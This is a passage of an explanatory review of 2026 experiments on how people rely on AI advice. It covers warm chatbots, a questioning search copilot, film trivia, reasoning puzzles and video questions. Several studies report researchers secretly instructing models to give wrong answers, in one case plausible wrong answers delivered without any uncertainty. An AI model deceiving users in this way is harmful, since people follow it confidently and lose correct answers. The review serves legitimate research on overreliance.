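But the two coefficients are almost the same. The difference of 0.06 is negligible given that each has a standard error of about 0.34, and the p-values fall just either side of the usual .05 cut-off. If warmth had an effect here, it most likely made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike, as trust did. With right and wrong answers combined, the effect on agreement was 0.47 and not significant (p = .077).

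The warm chatbot also did not clearly make people less accurate. Its coefficient for accuracy was −0.29 when its answers were wrong (p = .347) and 0.18 across all answers (p = .225). People can agree with more wrong answers without becoming much less accurate if some of them would otherwise have picked a different wrong option.

The researchers also argue that warmth affects people without their noticing, because only seven participants mentioned it when explaining their decisions. Four of the seven counted it against the chatbot. Failing to mention warmth is weak evidence of not noticing it, especially since participants rated the warm chatbot as warmer when asked (5.66 out of 7, compared with 4.78).

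A later experiment by the same group, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), found a different pattern. In it, 407 people in the United Kingdom decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' assessment, and decided again. Some got a warm assistant that used praise and emojis, and some got explanations framed around their job or hobbies.

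Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. The warm assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one did, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the warm assistant also tailored its explanations, it was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. People who reported more AI literacy were more likely to side with the assistant, which suggests that AI literacy may not be a general protection.

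The experiment didn't designate either the experts or the assistant as correct, so it can't show whether warmth makes errors harder to notice. But it does weaken the assumption that people always agree more with a friendlier chatbot.

### A copilot that refused to answer

If checking is largely a habit, it might be teachable. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot "copilot" to teach it. The copilot sat beside a page of search results and helped people judge information without answering their question. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was instructed to act as an expert in digital literacy.

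The copilot mostly asked questions and suggested ways to check. One was lateral reading, which means leaving a page to read about it in other sources. Another was the SIFT routine: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. The copilot had access only to what the person typed into the chat, not to their search queries, results or clicks.

The researchers recruited 261 people through Prolific and gave each of them one medical question: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (a pulling treatment) helps with low back pain. According to reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, only melatonin helps. Participants searched as they liked and then answered yes or no. Chance put them in one of three groups:

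- 88 people saw ten ordinary search results.
- 81 people saw the results with an AI overview above them. The researchers had told the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone's query asked for a direct answer to the medical question.
- 92 people saw the results, the same kind of misleading overview and the copilot.

| | Ordinary results | AI overview | AI overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
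| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Average queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Pages opened, averaged over everyone | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it.

The misleading overview clearly reduced accuracy. The best test of the copilot is to compare the second and third groups, which differed only in whether they had it. People with the copilot were right 9 percentage points more often, but the researchers didn't test this difference directly. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points worse to 24 points better, so the copilot may have helped a lot or not at all.

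The copilot group scored nearly 14 points lower on accuracy than the ordinary search group (p = .043). The difference missed significance only because Bink and colleagues had set a strict threshold of .0125 to allow for testing four hypotheses, so it doesn't support their claim that accuracy in the two groups matched. The copilot more likely made up for part of the harm from the overview at best.

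### Talking about checking instead of doing it

The researchers expected the copilot to make people open more pages. They report no significant difference in the number of results viewed, but the averages they compared include only the 166 people who opened at least one. When everyone is included, people with the copilot opened fewer than half as many pages as people with ordinary results. The overview accounts for some of this drop, as Google's overviews reduced clicks in the field experiment. But the share of people who opened any result was a further 22 percentage points lower when the copilot was there too.

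Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 sent it at least one message, and nearly all of those did so before they searched. They averaged about five exchanges over three minutes, in a study that the researchers had expected to last seven minutes in total. Many probably had little patience left for reading, especially since they earned a fixed £1.

Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. Based on the published figures, only about 4 points of this 22-point gap arise because people with ordinary results opened more pages and also saw no misleading overview. The rest may come from reading the pages, differences between the topics, or more careful people being more likely to click. *The Decision to Verify* found that visiting non-AI pages made no clear difference. One plausible reason for the contrast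 is how its questions were chosen.

Even a person who took the copilot's advice would have faced lopsided search results. About 40% of result descriptions said only that the treatment worked, and about 19% said only that it didn't. When the first description people clicked took one side, it was positive 97% of the time. This helped on melatonin, where 89.4% of answers were right. But on antioxidants and traction, where the right answer was no, people did worse than chance, with only 41.7% and 32.6% of answers right.

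Participants disagreed about whether the copilot's questions were useful. One said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others wanted an answer and found the questions tedious, and some just repeated the medical question. A few seemed to believe the copilot was searching on their behalf. Average confidence was slightly, but not significantly, lower with the copilot. The researchers interpret this as people becoming more aware of what they didn't know, but frustration could have had the same effect.

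People who had longer conversations gave somewhat better answers, but this relationship wasn't statistically significant either, and those people may have been more careful to begin with. A copilot that could see the search results might make checking easier by pointing to one that contradicted the overview. Teaching people to check may also help only later, when they search without help, and this study couldn't detect that because each person took part once and answered one question.

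## When the suggested answer is wrong by design

In most of the experiments so far, people had to give an answer even if they knew nothing about the subject. In everyday life they can also say "I don't know", which keeps them from acting on a false belief. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say so when an AI offers an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, and chose the questions and the model so that the suggested answers would nearly always be wrong.

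### Six questions about films

All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films:

- the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*;
- Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*;
- the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*;
- the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*;
- the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*;
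- Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*.

People rarely write about such details online, so a language model that has learned mostly from text is likely to invent an answer. These experiments used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. On three attempts at the pirate ship question, it named a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The right answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

Participants came from Prolific, earned a base payment of £0.30 and typed their answers in their own words. Two of the researchers read every response and decided whether the person had declined to answer. They counted blanks, "I don't know" and random typing as declining, but not a hesitant guess such as "green?".

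In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with an optional button that sent the question to the model. Everyone could decline any question. People without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%.

The model had failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b with 310 new people, using stored replies. Anyone who pressed the button saw one of three replies the model had given to that question in Study 1a. This time people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

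### Adding money, then showing the advice unasked

The first two studies had no penalty for wrong answers. In Study 2, half of the 812 participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. All participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

In Study 3, with 843 people, the researchers reminded those playing for money of the payments at every question. They left out the confidence ratings because they suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing in Study 2, where people without the AI had declined to answer less often than in the first two studies. Study 4, with 853 people, was the same as Study 3 except that the model's reply appeared automatically beside every question.

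| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions, so any answer that isn't right or "I don't know" is wrong. In Study 3 without money, wrong answers rose from about 40% of questions to 88% when people had the AI. About 30 points of that rise match the fall in "I don't know", and the other 17 match the fall in right answers. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, the AI must therefore have led people to give wrong answers even to questions they would otherwise have got right.

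Showing the advice automatically made little difference to how often people declined. This is unsurprising because people in Study 3 had asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions when no money was at stake. Study 4 still matters because AI summaries on real search pages also appear automatically. But those summaries sit above links to other sources, while participants in Study 4 saw only the question and the reply.

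### What ten cents changed

Money made people with the AI 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate in all three studies. They also asked for advice less often, with average requests falling from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3.

In Study 4, accuracy still doubled, from 7% to 14%, when nobody could avoid the advice, so asking for it less often can't be the whole explanation. With money at stake, people must have rejected more of the suggestions they saw. It isn't clear what they relied on instead. They took part online and could have looked up the answers, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone did.

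The payments had less effect on how often people declined to answer. They made no clear difference in Study 2, where the researchers explained them only once. In Study 3 they raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the AI and by 6 points with it. In Study 4 they raised the share by 6 points with the AI, but the 5-point rise without the AI could have been due to chance.

Under these rules, a person with a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

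$0.10*p* − $0.10(1 − *p*) = $0.20*p* − $0.10

from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 50%. The published averages imply that people without the AI lost between 3 and 7 cents over the six questions, and people with it lost between 36 and 39 cents. Both groups would have done better to decline everything, but the people with the AI gave up far more.

### A prediction that failed

Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that financial incentives would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to the AI would weaken this effect because the temptation to use a ready answer would override the incentive to decline.

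Studies 2, 3 and 4 did not find significant support for the prediction that the AI would weaken the effect of money. The effect with the AI minus the effect without it was −3.4, −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points, respectively, and none of these differences was statistically significant (p = .312, .506 and .784). Their average, weighted by precision, is −2 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −6 to +2, so a modest weakening remains possible.

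The researchers conclude that the AI and the money acted largely independently. That is true of the changes in percentage points, but not of the proportional changes. In Studies 3 and 4, money raised the rate of declining roughly fivefold among people with the AI, from under 2% to between 7% and 8%, but by less than a third among people without it. Proportionally, money had a larger effect on people with the AI, which is the opposite of the prediction. Even after the increase, they declined far less often than people who worked alone.

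### Confidence without knowledge

The confidence ratings in Study 2 show how badly the advice damaged calibration:

| | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money | 73.5 | 17% |

If the ratings are read as percentages, people without the AI were well calibrated on average, while people with it were about 66 points too confident when no money was at stake. The paper's abstract says confidence nearly doubled, which fits the groups playing for money, but in the groups playing without money, confidence was about two and a half times as high with the AI.

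Some of the people without the AI were rating an "I don't know", which may have pulled their average down. This can't explain much of the gap, because even if they had all rated the questions they declined at zero, their average for the questions they answered would have been about 36.

People may have stopped declining because they felt more confident. A person whose confidence goes from 30 to 76 will decline less even if the threshold at which they decide they know enough to respond stays the same. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers that threshold. To show this, they would have to compare people who felt equally confident and find that those with the AI declined less. They collected both measures in Study 2 but don't report this comparison. They do list trust in the AI, a lower perceived cost of answering, and the fluency of the text as explanations that future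 work should separate.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but people could only act on what they knew about it. As far as the published procedure shows, nobody warned them that it was unreliable, told them the model's name or gave them feedback on their answers.

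Many participants had probably used other chatbots that were good at film trivia. Someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* and thinks the AI has a 74% chance of being right should follow it, because they would expect to earn nearly five cents per answer and nothing for declining. Their mistake is overestimating the AI, and they had little chance to discover this during the study. Guo and colleagues measure reliance by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. These participants would probably fare much better by that standard than by their scores.

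A few errors in the stored replies could have warned participants. One reply named Monica Bellucci as the actress who played Monica, but Paola Cortellesi played her. Another described Agatha's birthmark as a pentagram on her neck, although it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. A person who had seen the film might have noticed these errors, but anyone else would have needed another source. The model's most obvious weakness was that its replies to the same question disagreed, but participants had little chance to see this because the program displayed only one of the three stored replies.

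Giving up a right answer is harder to excuse. Some participants must have remembered or been able to guess the red and white football kit, then written "blue" or "yellow" because the AI suggested it. Whether that was reasonable depends on how sure they were before they saw the suggestion. The experiments didn't record participants' first answers, so the results don't show who gave up a firm memory and who gave up a guess.

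The paper doesn't report how often answers matched the advice either, but the scores suggest that copying was very common. Two of the 18 stored replies, a white football kit and a green turtle, contained an answer the researchers accepted, so someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 11%. Without a financial incentive, people with the AI scored between 7% and 11%.

### Different models, different results

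The drop in accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. They report that all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, but were often right on the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, according to the researchers' own list of acceptable answers. People who copied either model would have scored about 83%, three times the score of people working alone.

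Marcoccia and colleagues say they wanted to see how people respond to a systematically unreliable answer, and they don't claim to measure how accurate AI assistants are. The fall from 28% to 10% is therefore not an estimate of how often people are misled in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Averaged over the three studies, people without money at stake were right 27.5% of the time alone and 9.2% with the AI. If we assume they would be right 90% of the time when the AI was right, access to it would raise their average accuracy unless it was wrong on more than roughly three-quarters of the questions. An AI wrong this often could still help because people knew so little about these details on their own.

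That calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". This is roughly true when the question is about the colour of a cartoon turtle, but someone who wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together may take both instead of asking a pharmacist. The near-disappearance of "I don't know" would matter most for questions like the one about medicines.

As the researchers acknowledge, no one has yet tested whether people would also stop saying "I don't know" with a model that is usually right. They probably would, since they could hardly tell from the replies how accurate the model was. Most of their answers would then be right, so fewer people saying "I don't know" would often be an improvement. An experiment that varied the model's accuracy and told some participants what it was could show whether people go back to saying "I don't know" when they have reason to.

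### Cognitive surrender

Marcoccia and colleagues built on experiments with reasoning puzzles in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested for it with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

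In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification. Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions.

| First experiment | No AI | AI with right answer | AI with wrong answer |
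|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI, if they opened the chat | | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it). Those who happened to get more wrong suggestions were not clearly less confident.

The 79.8% surrender rate includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong suggestions were the tempting wrong answers to the puzzles. If participants who left the chat closed scored 45.8%, like the people without AI, then participants must have scored about 19% on the questions where they opened it and got a wrong answer. That is 27 points lower than people working alone, so the chatbot may have changed the outcome in only about a third of the cases in which people followed it.

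Across all three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, their final answer matched it in 73.2% of cases. Shaw and Nave classify all of these as cognitive surrender, including any cases in which the person had already worked through the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be rational, and in their first experiment it did not lower people's accuracy on average. People with the chatbot averaged about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people alone. If half of the suggestions were right, someone who copied all of them would have scored 50%. The people with the chatbot were somewhat selective, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones.

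In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the AI, but it didn't clearly change how often people who opened the chat followed a wrong answer (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without).

The third experiment is closest to Studies 2 to 4 on films. Some of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong suggestions they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right suggestions slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

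This is a larger improvement than money alone produced in the film studies. Feedback may be the reason, because it let people discover that the chatbot was sometimes wrong. The tasks also differed. People can check a puzzle by redoing the sum, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. The experiment always combined money with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

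The third experiment also gave each person one question without the AI. People given a financial incentive and feedback got 64.2% of these questions right, about the same as the 63.3% they scored with the AI available. The AI no longer raised average accuracy once people had these reasons to try.

### A video assistant that turned deceptive

In the film and puzzle experiments, the researchers gave people nothing to check the AI against. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI. Their 917 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom answered questions about YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. For example, they had to find how many bolts go around the Titan's door.

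Each person answered three rounds of three questions, with one topic per round. Half the groups had videos shorter than a minute, and the other half had videos of one to five minutes. For each length, one group had only the videos. A second group also had a helpful assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could process the videos. A third had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers and never to sound unsure. Its accuracy then fell from over 90% to about 10%.

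The researchers also tracked whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who had no AI.

| | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI, watched the relevant part | +3 | +7 |
| Helpful AI, didn't watch it | +27 | +35 |
| Deceiving AI, watched it | −9 | −5 |
| Deceiving AI, didn't watch it | −29 | −32 |

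The abstract gives the largest loss as a drop "of up to 32%", which the main text shows is in percentage points. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a long video, about 50% of answers were right without AI and about 17% with the deceiving assistant, a relative drop of roughly two-thirds.

These comparisons have a weakness because participants chose whether to watch. Without AI, people watched the relevant part for about three-quarters of the questions, so the minority who skipped it may have been less careful or thought they knew the answer. With AI, far more people skipped it, so the two groups of non-watchers differ in more than whether they had AI.

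Including everyone avoids this problem. Based on the published shares, overall accuracy on long videos was roughly 76% without AI, 88% with the helpful assistant and 40% with the deceiving one. At these rates, an assistant that behaved like the deceiving one more than about a quarter of the time would lower accuracy overall. This limit is much lower than for the film questions because people could do well without AI by watching the video.

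Participants had reason to trust the assistant, which had been right about nine times out of ten in the first two rounds. They also used it more as the study went on. With long videos and the helpful assistant, the share of questions for which people consulted only the AI rose from 36.7% in the first round to 58.8% in the third. Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect trust built up in the earlier rounds, not a general response to a deceptive assistant.

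Some people did become suspicious. In the last round, participants with short videos asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of questions when it was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. But people still consulted only the deceptive assistant for about half of the questions on long videos.

Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, the helpful assistant or the deceiving one, and it was only slightly lower when they hadn't watched the relevant part. People who took a false answer from the assistant felt about as sure as people who had seen the true one for themselves. In the film study, the AI more than doubled confidence, probably because people started out less sure. Few of them could recall the details of an obscure film without AI, so their confidence had plenty of room to rise.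 In the video study, most people without AI had just watched the answer and were already near the top of the scale.
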